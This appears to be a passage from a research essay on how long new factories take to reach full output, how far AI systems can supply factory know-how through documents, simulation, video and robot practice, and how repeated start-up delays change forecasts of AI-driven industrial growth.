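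This would fit Teece's finding that repeated start-ups make transfers cheaper, and also *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019), a laboratory experiment in which people carried learning from one ramp to the next. But it compares the second fab's plan with the first fab's actual result. The first fab's two years also included the labour trouble, so even a faster second start wouldn't show how much the operators had learned.

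TSMC (2022) said in December 2022 that construction of the second fab had begun, so the fab will take at least four and a half years from the start of construction to reach volume production, compared with about three and a half for the first. Much of the extra time is spent waiting for tools. In January 2026, TSMC said on its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the building was complete, but the tools were not due for at least another nine months.

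Demand affects the schedule too. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC moved the start of mass production there forward from 2028 because American customers urged it to. A forecaster should therefore measure learning from when the tools arrive, but count from groundbreaking to estimate when chips will be available.

TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The firm plans to invest a total of 265 billion dollars in Arizona. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it is also building 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that a limited number of Taiwanese engineers are available to start a foreign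 fab. Each new Arizona fab can draw on more local experience than the last, but building many at once will leave fewer of the most experienced people for each.

### When the visiting engineers leave

Battery makers also send their own people to new plants. *Copy Exactly!*, another encyclopedia article, describes how the American firm A123 Systems copied its South Korean operations on a larger scale in the United States, with help from Korean engineers who knew the process. A123 still had to replace defective cells from its Michigan plant in 2012 because a welding machine was miscalibrated, and it went bankrupt later that year.

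Suddenly losing such people can delay a plant, as an immigration raid in Georgia showed. On 4 September 2025 American officers raided the site where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building a battery plant and detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Many of the Koreans were there to install equipment, and some had short-stay business visas or had entered without a visa under a waiver scheme. Most flew home about a week later. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the plant would be at least two to three months late.

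Visas caused this interruption, but a shortage of know-how lengthened the expected delay. If local fitters could have installed the machines, the firms could have replaced the Koreans in a few weeks. The estimate is rough, because Muñoz made it within days of the raid and it includes any time spent waiting for new visas or persuading worried employees to return. The plant wasn't yet making batteries, so the raid is evidence of how much installation depended on visiting specialists, but not of whether local staff could have run a finished line without them. Within a month the American government confirmed that Koreans could use business visas to install and repair equipment.

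The recall of Chinese engineers from India comes closer to testing a working plant. In mid-2025 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, reportedly told more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians to leave its factories in southern India. They had been training workers and helping run the lines as Apple prepared a new model. Chinese officials had reportedly been discouraging firms from sending skilled staff and equipment to India. The iPhone 17 still went on sale on time in September, and India supplied some of the first phones.

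The on-time launch is good evidence that the plants could manage without those particular people. It is weaker evidence that they no longer needed experienced outsiders, because Foxconn could send engineers from Taiwan to replace them. The plants had also been assembling iPhones for about six years. The recall may still have been expensive, since the plants could have launched on time by accepting more scrap or paying for overtime.

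China has also restricted the export of the know-how itself. In July 2025 its commerce ministry began requiring a licence to export certain methods of making cathode (positive electrode) materials for lithium iron phosphate batteries, a cheap type in which Chinese firms lead. A Chinese company may therefore need its government's permission to use its own process in a plant it owns abroad.

How long this delays a plant depends on what the plant makes. One that only assembles cells can keep importing the cathode material from China. One that was going to make the material must wait for a licence, which may take months. If the government refuses, the plant has to develop a process itself or buy one elsewhere. Closing that gap in know-how could easily take years, even with all the machines in place.

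### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai plant is the best-known example of fast copying. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that it went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, while new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months and most Western ones two years or more. Production also rose quickly. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and said by the end of the year that the plant could make more than 3,000 cars a week, close to its initial design capacity of 150,000 a year. Tesla's statement is weaker evidence than several months of steady output at that rate would be.

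Tesla started producing the Model 3 in California in July 2017 and needed about a year to reach 5,000 cars a week, partly because it had tried to automate too much. The Shanghai line could leave out what hadn't worked there.

Shanghai also had plenty of experienced car workers, because Volkswagen and General Motors had run joint ventures there for decades, and this would have made the line much easier to staff. Local suppliers probably contributed less to the fast start, since only about 30 per cent of the parts by value came from China at the end of 2019. They mattered more afterwards, when Tesla needed larger volumes and lower costs. A country with good workers but few suppliers might manage a similar start if it could import parts freely, but it would then have trouble raising volumes and cutting costs as Tesla did.

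Much of the speed came from the city, which wanted the plant and approved it quickly, and from contractors, who did much of the work in parallel. Denain and Rivière also report that American car makers can refit an existing assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, about as long as Tesla took to build from bare ground in Shanghai. That suggests permits and construction take up most of the extra year or more that a new Western car plant needs. But Louisville also kept its experienced workers, so refitting a plant with new staff would probably take longer.

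## How much factory know-how AI systems can supply

The battery plant in Georgia fell behind schedule because the people who knew how to install its machines had to go home. An AI system with the same know-how could have continued guiding local fitters through the work. But it would first have had to learn the job from documents, machine records, simulation, trial and error on real equipment, or watching and instructing workers through cameras and headsets. Each of these leaves out some of what a good fitter knows. Tests of what AI systems can do also go out of date quickly, because the best models of late 2026 can do things that the models of 2025 could not.

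### Drawings and manuals

Documents are the easiest source of know-how for an AI system to use. It can read a supplier's archive quickly and in most major languages, so the language barrier that Meiji Japan overcame with dictionaries and translators matters much less now. An AI system could have searched all 96,000 drawings of the aircraft whose production moved to Romania for contradictions before anyone cut metal, although the supplier would still have had to resolve them. Wrong documents are more dangerous than missing ones. Canadian operators had departed from faulty cockpit drawings for years, and an AI system that knew only the drawings would have passed those faults on to the Romanians.

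Machining is a good test of how far written knowledge goes, because textbooks cover it thoroughly and a plan for cutting a part either works or doesn't. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Karvonen asked leading models how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. Karvonen had machined prototype rocket engine parts and considered this one routine. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro could not describe the part correctly, and either overlooked obvious features or invented holes. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans did not work. It usually proposed clamping the part at the end that needed a hole and then turning the clamp, which would still have blocked the drill.

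The part was also more than ten times as long as it was thick, and Gemini missed that this would probably make it bend or vibrate under an ordinary cut. Karvonen's remedy was to start with a bar four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to size in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the section next to the tool. Mentors commonly teach this trick, but it contradicts the usual advice to take several light passes, so a model that knows the textbook better will not necessarily find it.

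Andy, a co-founder of the engineering firm Amodo, ran a more systematic test in 2026, described in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, planned how to make two lathe parts from drawings, and Andy scored each plan on 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. The models always noticed when a bar was too short to hold safely and mostly put the steps in the right order. But they sometimes confused dimensions or forgot steps such as supporting the free end of the bar, and no run succeeded on the harder part. Asking the models to review their own plans did not raise their scores, even with twenty lines of hints.

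Nearly every check matters, because an early mistake usually spoils what follows. Suppose a plan has 40 checks and a model has a 95 per cent chance of passing each one, independently of the others. About 13 per cent of its plans would then pass all 40. That figure rises to 45 per cent if the chance of passing each check is 98 per cent, and to 82 per cent if it is 99.5 per cent. A seemingly small improvement in a model's average score can therefore take it from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

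Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a jump in spatial reasoning and shows a car transmission that Astra modelled in 3D. The earlier failures help explain why machining is hard, but they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

### What a simulator can check

*MillBill* (November 2026) reports a newer machining test on 100 parts from a design-sharing website. In its system, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers chooses the operations, cutters and speeds. Ordinary geometry software then works out the cutter's path, simulates the cut and reports where excess metal remains or the cutter has gone too deep, so the model can revise its plan.

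This system left 97.4 per cent of the target surface within 0.1 millimetres of the design. GPT-6 Astra, writing its own geometry code, managed 94.3 per cent. The geometry software without any language model reached 97.0 per cent, so the small model added only 0.4 percentage points. The score may understate the small model's contribution, because it covers only shape, while a good choice of cutter or speed might mainly make the tool last longer. The score also doesn't measure whether the finished part is usable, and a part whose only fault is one undersized hole could score 99 per cent but still have to be scrapped.

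Even so, Astra's score is far better than Karvonen's results would have suggested. Astra's task was easier in one respect, because it worked from a 3D file and did not have to interpret a picture. Commercial software has also combined AI with conventional programs. Fortune (2025) reports that the machining software company CloudNC divided the question of how to make a part into about 30 smaller problems and trained a small AI model to solve each one.

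A simulation includes only the physics someone put into it. MillBill's simulation removes whatever material the cutter passes through, so a slender brass part could come out perfect on the screen even if the real one would bend away from the tool. Karvonen accepts that software can accurately simulate most machining operations, but points out that many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator. Intel's engineers could have used a simulator to find out whether their pipe bends mattered, but only if someone had already modelled the gas in those pipes correctly.

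AI systems may help by building more of the simulators. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests whether models can turn written descriptions into mechanical simulations, and finds that performance keeps improving with larger and newer models. Someone still has to measure the real machine to check the simulation.

### Watching workers and telling them what to do

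A camera on a headset gives an AI system some of what an apprentice learns by standing beside an expert. The system can also process video from a hundred experts at once and prompt them to explain why they do the same job differently. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model is 91.3 per cent accurate at finding key moments in video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. That is accurate enough to remind a worker who has moved on too soon, but not yet to replace an inspector, because about one judgement in eleven is wrong.

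In *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026) used repair videos as a stand-in for factory work and turned them into structured descriptions of each procedure. Their method made the descriptions more complete. But people who film repair guides try to show every step, unlike experts working on a production line.

AI systems can also interview experts. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for the energy industry that combines structured interviews with asking experts to think aloud while they solve a problem. Interviewing should work best for know-how that nobody bothered to record, and less well for skills that depend on feel. *IM-Chat* (2025), a paper on injection moulding of plastic parts, notes that current systems often neglect the intuition of skilled workers.

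Cameras don't record force or smell, and some workers will not want to teach the system. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of how knowledge workers share their expertise with AI systems, cites research on whether awareness of AI leads employees to hide what they know. A worker who expects the system to replace him has much the same reason to withhold knowledge as the German rocket engineers, who knew it was their only bargaining power.

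Teaching beginners is a separate problem from learning from experts, and the best evidence on it comes from a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks without a teacher. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the full laboratory workflow, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five parts, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

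So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn manual work better from demonstrations than from descriptions.

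Later models may do better. According to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The result also depended on how well people used the models. Participants had only four hours of training with them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. With a headset that sends the model continuous video, a beginner would not need to know what to photograph. Factory operators also learn a narrower job and often have an experienced colleague nearby. The effect would therefore probably be larger in a factory, but a forecaster can't estimate how much larger from these differences alone.

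Experiments in ordinary workplaces are more encouraging, but they mostly concern office and service work. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a finding that AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for novices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) mentions earlier evidence that such systems spread the practices of more capable workers to less skilled ones, which is what a new factory needs. In its own experiment at Alibaba, however, AI improved conversations with customers but not how well their problems were resolved. Factory operators could similarly find an AI assistant pleasant and helpful while the scrap rate stayed the same.

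Customer support also suits AI unusually well, because most of the job is done in words. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists consultants, web developers and customer service agents as the kinds of workers studied in randomised trials. Comparable trials with factory workers are hard to find, so there is no good estimate of how much an AI assistant shortens start-up time.

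### Machine records

A modern machine may log its temperature, pressure and vibration many times a second. By comparing these logs with inspection results, an AI system can sometimes find a cause that no expert has noticed. Machine records are therefore a promising source of what Collins called unrecognized knowledge. For example, if the early laser builders had kept measurements from enough lasers, the data might have pointed to the transformer that everyone considered unimportant.

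Factories often fail to keep their most useful data. A car maker may specify one colour worldwide but buy some materials locally, so that a plastic bumper comes out slightly different from the metal body. Engineers adjust the pigment or the process, paint test pieces and repeat until the colours match. The results of these trials end up in emails, spreadsheets and people's memories, so the team launching the next car has to rediscover much of what they showed. Each launch budget is for getting one car into production, and nobody has money for records that would help with the next.

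Machine shops may have similar neglected data. Andy suspects that old hard drives around the world hold drawings alongside the programs machinists used to cut the parts, which would make excellent training material. But the programs probably don't show how the machinist held the part or how many earlier versions were scrapped.

Even complete logs mostly describe normal running. If a furnace has always stayed within five degrees of its target, its records can't show what happens twenty degrees above it, so someone has to run the furnace that hot to find out. A new plant starts with no records of its own, so it needs those of older plants, whose owners may be no more willing to share them than the rival laser laboratories were.

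### Practice on real equipment

Trial and error on real machines can supply know-how that nobody has described, filmed or modelled, but it is expensive. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars' worth of damage while learning to machine parts, and warns that a single mistake can easily cost hundreds of thousands. Some faults also appear only after years of use. Faster thinking doesn't help much with either problem, and it doesn't shorten physical steps such as the day a coating may need to cure.

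Most of the recent evidence comes from robots. Google DeepMind announced a new robot model in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into actions. Humanoid robots running the model sorted loose metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Xiaomi has tried a humanoid at an assembly station in its car factory (Christa, *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*).

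Two other tests put general-purpose language models in control of robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers one by the robotics company XDOF, in which real two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers the other, which used a simulated humanoid and ten household and light industrial tasks.

| Test | When | Success rate |
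| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting brackets on Mercedes-Benz lines | November 2026 | 96% with Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| Assembly station at Xiaomi's car factory | From March 2026 | 90.2%, rising to 98% within months |
| 16 tasks with real two-armed robots | September to November 2026 | 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra, then 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | November 2026 | 61 of 100 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra |

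The factory robots did best because each one repeated a single narrow job, but small differences in success rate still matter. In March, Xiaomi's robot ran for three hours at 76 seconds a cycle, or about 142 cycles. At a 90.2 per cent success rate it would fail about 14 times, and at 98 per cent about three times. Xiaomi puts human workers one percentage point higher, which would mean one or two failures. A worker would have to stay beside a robot that succeeds 90.2 per cent of the time, but could look after several at 98 per cent.

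The Mercedes figure is harder to interpret because the test was a proof of concept and, as 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the companies disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the speed of the line. Mercedes-Benz also had a stake in the robot's success, since it had announced an investment in Apptronik, the robot's maker, according to Metalworking News. The most useful detail for estimating start-up time is the statement by Apptronik's chief executive that a few weeks of extra training improved performance markedly and that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

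In 2025 a humanoid robot at BMW Group's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, positioned sheet metal for welding in ten-hour shifts. Over ten months it supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. This shows that a robot can do one job on a working line for most of a year, but the robot had little to do with the other jobs on those cars.

General-purpose models are less reliable, but one model can attempt many more jobs. In the simulated test, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor perfectly in all ten attempts. Yet across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Google's own tests were similarly uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate of Google's model rose from zero to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox, but only to 52 per cent at sweeping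 rubbish into a dustpan. A planner therefore needs a test of the particular job, because an average over many tasks could be far too high or too low for that job.

These figures may also be out of date within months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising only 8 points in the previous year. Performance on precision tasks, which matter a great deal in assembly, showed no measurable improvement in the year to August 2026 and then improved sharply. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

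### Copying a trained system

An AI system's skill is stored in files, so its owner can copy everything it has learned to another machine in minutes, including what nobody can explain. By contrast, each foreman who taught at Stalingrad or Pohang could be in only one place at a time, and the trainees took what they had learned with them when they left.

In Artificial Analysis's test, each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. Each of its ten scored attempts then started from a copy of those files, in a scene with a different room and lighting. Companies can also copy the trained model itself. Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 works with a humanoid's five-fingered hands and with another robot's two-fingered grippers, so at least some skills may carry over between machines of different shapes.

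Much more practice is worthwhile for robots than for human workers, because an owner can copy what a few robots learn to many others, while each person has to learn a job from the beginning. Suppose a set of assembly jobs takes 10,000 hours of robot practice to learn. Ten robots that practise for 20 hours a day and pool what they learn would finish in 50 days. If the owner then copies the result to a thousand robots, the practice comes to only ten hours per robot.

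Pooling also helps with rare faults. If a certain bearing fails once every five years on each machine, a mechanic at a small plant may never see it fail. A system connected to 1,000 such machines would record about 200 failures a year. It could warn staff at a new plant about a fault they had never seen, if the owners of the other machines agreed to share their records.

A copied AI system may still work less well in a new plant. Coarser steel, a worn gripper or a camera in a slightly different place can spoil a skill that worked well in the first plant, which is a good reason to keep the plants alike. Identical systems also tend to make the same mistakes, so one error can produce scrap in fifty factories at once. Where people do the manual work, the owner can copy the AI instructor but not the workers' manual skill. AI instructors would have reduced Pohang's need for foreign ones, but the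 Korean crews would still have had to practise.

### Does tacit knowledge need bodies and years?

Karvonen makes a modern version of the argument that physical skill is hard to acquire without a body and long experience. Machinists don't write down every consideration because it is quicker to teach someone beside the machine. An AI system can learn from a programmer's code and its history of changes, but much of what a machinist knows can be learned only from how tools and materials behave. Mistakes may also be too expensive, or take too long to show up, for a system to learn by making millions of them.

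The opposing view is that much of this knowledge seems tacit only because nobody recorded the experiments that produced it. On this view, an engineer who knows how to match the color of a bumper to a car door is remembering forty trials, and a plant that had logged the pigments, materials and resulting shades could give an AI system the same experience. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and proposes systems that track how an expert perceives weak signals over time, so that they can model what the expert notices as well as what he decides.

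The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of know-how. Paint matching has a few measurable inputs and a measurable result, so good records should capture most of it. Fitting a stiff connector depends on what the worker feels in their fingers, which a camera can't record. A robot with force sensors could learn to do it, but only by fitting connectors.

Recent robot results support the claim that factory know-how requires physical practice better than the claim that it takes years to acquire. The factory robots needed practice or extra training for their particular jobs, but training took weeks at Apptronik and improvement took months at Xiaomi, while a supervisor at Ford's South African plant needed 18 months of training. The robots also learned without anyone putting the skill into words, so people's inability to explain what they know, which Polanyi described, is less of an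 obstacle than it first appears. The comparison makes the robots look better than they are, because sorting brackets is a narrower job than a supervisor's, which includes dealing with whatever goes wrong.

Much of the know-how whose absence delayed past factories was supervisory, such as how to install unfamiliar machines, tell whether bad castings came from the iron or the crew, and restart a stopped line. None of the robot tests covers this work, and the machining tests end before the metal is cut. AI systems may already be good at the diagnostic part, since it is largely reasoning from measurements and asking for more. A convincing test would randomly assign AI assistance to some new production lines and not others, then compare their scrap rates and the months they take to reach design capacity.

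## Adjusting forecasts of AI-directed production for start-up time

Without trials of AI assistance on new production lines, forecasters of AI-directed production have to assume a start-up time. Only one of three recent forecasts includes a separate figure for start-up time, and only for a few industries.

### What the forecasts predict

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, forecasts growth in stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Better-directed workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms about three times as much, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which the note rounds to about 10. The version posted on a discussion forum says this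 could happen within a few years.

In the next stage, robots build more robots, and their number doubles in about a year. Forethought gets this figure in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its buildings and machines are worth, so it could replace them in two years, and good AI management might halve that time. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this second figure to between one and two years because new robots would need new factories, then shortens it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers. The appendix gives a less certain estimate of "a few years".

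In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) supposes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, and estimates how fast industry could then reproduce itself without new production technology. The estimates use American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With robots in place of workers and all output reinvested, production doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output goes to consumers, doubling takes 20 months.

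Denain and Rivière ask more narrowly how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They assume ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything. Judging by wartime surges in the production of tanks, aircraft and drones, they get 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. Counting factories and components gives a lower range. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, compared with about 16,000 in 2025.

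### Where start-up time enters

The tenfold gain depends on new workers and better management taking effect almost at once, but half the manual workforce would be new to the job and would need machines. The threefold gain from better management also looks high. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, from Binder's technical series, reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. It attributes only about a third of the variation between plants to things AI could replace, such as management and workers' education. Closing that part of the gap would raise an average plant's output by roughly 12 per cent, close to the 17 per cent that consultants achieved in Indian weaving plants. The two sources may measure productivity differently, but replacing the threefold gain with 12 per cent reduces the total gain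 from 12-fold to about 4.5-fold.

For the robot stage, Forethought's note calls construction time a small factor, because people can build very ambitious factories in less than a year when they really try. Tesla's Shanghai plant supports that, but Tesla was copying a production line that already worked and could hire experienced car workers. The note does not separately account for the months of start-up after construction.

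Binder compares AI workers to skilled labourers arriving in the economy, and calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when such AI will exist. But skilled labour wasn't enough at Stalingrad, where some 200 specialists arrived before there were machines for them. A more basic problem is that start-up delays recur at every plant. A three-year delay in adoption makes industry reach each later size three years late, but if every plant loses a year to start-up, industry falls further behind with each doubling.

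The technical series includes some delays. The main estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* allows an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and that month has to cover transport, installation and commissioning. *Part 3* adds a separate delay after construction for 19 industries, mainly metals, mining, refining, chemicals, cement, chips, aircraft and power, and assumes AI could cut that delay to about a third of its length. The series apparently assumes that most other plants reach full output as soon as they are finished. That is a large omission if those plants include machinery makers, which would account for 17 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with 1 per cent today.

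National statistics such as the 2017 tables also barely reflect the poor output of plants that are starting up. If industry grows by 2 per cent a year and each new plant takes a year to start, only about 2 per cent of plants are starting up at any time. In an industry that doubles every year or two, around a third could be.

Denain and Rivière say that the 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers needed to make 10 million humanoids a year could train while the plants are being built, since most of the jobs don't require advanced skills. Pohang's rolling crews trained during construction, but they practised in Japanese mills that were already running. Humanoid makers have few working factories where crews could do the same. RoboFab, a factory run by the American firm Agility, makes 150 to 500 robots a year against a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière's estimate of the floor space the industry needs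 assumes that RoboFab will reach 60 per cent of that target. Its low output may reflect weak demand more than a slow start, because few buyers have useful work for humanoids yet.

Their wartime comparison needs no correction because it uses what factories actually made, including in bad months, but their estimate based on factories and components may need one. Suppose each new plant starts six months later than they expect, so that output at the end of 2030 is what they expected for the middle of that year. They estimate production of about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand surges and 5 to 10 million three years later, which means output roughly triples or quadruples every year. At that rate, a six-month delay would reduce the figure for the end of 2030 to about 3 to 5 million.

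### A delay at every plant

A simple formula shows how much repeated delays slow growth. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the three forecasts, though *Part 3* uses an equation of the same form for construction delays. Suppose that plants put all their output into building more plants, and that each new plant yields nothing for a while before it works at full rate. Then

*g* = *r* · exp(−*gT*).

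Here *r* is the rate at which working plants produce new plants. At *r* = 0.693 a year, working plants worth 100 million dollars produce new plants at a rate of 69.3 million dollars a year. *T* is the time in years before a new plant starts producing, and *g* is the growth rate of the whole stock of plants. exp(−*gT*) means 2.718 raised to the power −*gT*. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by *g*.

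Only plants that already existed *T* years ago are producing today. In a stock growing at rate *g*, they make up a share exp(−*gT*) of the total. Since *g* appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value for *g* and adjust it until the two sides match.

With *r* = 0.693, doubling takes 1 year if *T* is zero. It takes about 1.6 years if *T* is one year, in which case 36 per cent of plants are idle at any moment. If *T* is 22 months, the time Stalingrad took to report reaching its design rate, doubling takes about 1.9 years.

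But Stalingrad did make tractors during those months. A plant whose output climbs steadily to the full rate over 22 months loses only 11 months of full output, which gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years. Stalingrad made perhaps a third of what it could have made at the full rate, so it lost the equivalent of about 15 months, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. *T* should therefore be the number of months of full output that a plant loses, which is usually less than its start-up time.

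*T* must also exclude any construction time already included in *r*. Binder's *Part 1* gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year before delays, and 0.59 with a delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The formula also gives 0.59 with the average of those delays, 3.5 months, for every plant, so it closely matches Binder's much more detailed calculation. To include start-up losses, a forecaster should start from 0.70 and add the lost months to the 3.5-month delay. Losing six months raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.4 years, and losing twelve raises it to 1.7. Binder's "well under two years" therefore still holds if every plant has a moderately bad start, but only narrowly.

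A month of lost output after construction matters more than a month of construction time. *Part 1* points out that builders commit materials gradually, so the average piece of a factory sits unused for only half the construction time. During start-up, the whole factory sits unused. Eliminating one completely idle month at the end is therefore worth about as much as finishing construction two months sooner.

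Delays slow growth most at the beginning. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the change from today's economy to the fastest-growing one. With half of output invested, energy production takes 2.6 years to double if there are no delays, 4.3 years if all new capital takes six months to become productive, and 5.8 years if it takes a year. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal for such growth, so it has to expand those industries before it can equip many others, and each round of expansion has to wait for the previous one. *Part 2* acknowledges that early construction may be slower while people are still learning automated methods. Start-up should also be slower, because the first plants will be first copies.

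The fastest forecasts are the most sensitive to start-up time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a 100,000-dollar robot could earn a return of 200 per cent a year, ignoring the time needed to build factories. If *r* is 2, the number of robots doubles in about four months. If every plant loses a year to start-up, doubling takes ten months. Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. But if the start-up delay *T* stays at one year, an eightfold rise in *r* from 0.693 makes growth only about three times as fast.

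### What makes the delay longer or shorter

The figures below are illustrative and again use *r* = 0.693. They start from a known design whose first copies each lose 12 months of output.

| Assumption | Months lost per plant | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First copies of a known design | 12 | 1.6 years |
| Tenth copy | 4 | 1.2 years |
| AI systems share know-how at once | 4 | 1.2 years |
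| New design | 24 | 2.0 years |
| Known design, two tiers of new suppliers starting in sequence | 36 | 2.4 years |

The figure for the tenth copy assumes that the loss falls by 30 per cent each time the number of copies doubles. This holds only if later plants open late enough to use lessons from the earlier ones. If ten plants open in the same month, each will have the loss of a first copy, and an industry that doubles every year or so will start many plants before earlier ones are running well.

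AI could largely fix this, because once one plant solves a fault, the solution can be in the other nine plants' instructions the next day. The figure in the table assumes that know-how from AI saves eight of the twelve months and that physical trials take the other four. The split could easily be less favourable. *Part 3* says an advanced chip wafer spends about 90 days in production. If engineers need results from four consecutive complete runs, they need about a year, however fast they think. Binder assumes that AI could cut the production time to a third, which would reduce the year to four months. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone who works on chip yields, suggests that AI might do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but as the title indicates, its author doubts that factories would speed up nearly as much.

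New designs take longer to start up, which is a problem for forecasts that rely on robots improving quickly. Each major redesign moves a plant's start-up time part of the way back to that of a first copy, as Intel recognised when it froze its process. A forecaster can reasonably assume either rapid redesign or start-ups as fast as a tenth copy's, but should be wary of assuming both.

New suppliers cause the longest delay in the table. The critical parts for humanoids are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of reducers would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If reducer makers expand while the robot factories are being built, the delays overlap and only the longer one matters, but if they wait for firm orders, the delays add up. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, which covers energy production,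 finds that materials pass through two or three transport stages on the way to a finished solar plant, so a short delay at each stage makes the total delay two or three times as long.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* raised a similar objection about chips, with one arguing that chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that it could limit growth even with huge spending. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. Extra factories can compensate for low yields, but they can't make the first factory produce usable chips any sooner. Binder's reply is therefore more convincing for later doublings than for the first.

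An error in *r* can matter even more than late suppliers. If each plant loses 12 months, halving *r* raises the doubling time from 1.6 to 2.6 years. Binder's growth rate falls by about 40 per cent if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected. For forecasts of doubling in a year or more, *r* is therefore the first thing to check, followed by whether the suppliers will start in sequence. Start-up time can easily matter more than *r* when the forecast is for doubling within a few months.

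### Checking a claim about fast scale-up

Anyone who says that a known design can be scaled up quickly should be able to answer most of these questions:

- Has any plant run this design near its design capacity for several months, and has anyone other than its developers managed it?
- Is the promised date for the end of construction, first output or steady output?
- How many months of full output will each new plant lose, and which comparable plants does that estimate come from?
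- Does the growth rate already include construction time?
- Where will the crews practise before their own plant opens?
- Which suppliers also need new plants, and have they started building them?
- Will the plants open one after another or all at once, and will the design change in between?
- If AI is supposed to shorten the start-up, has it done so on a similar line, compared with one that didn't use it?
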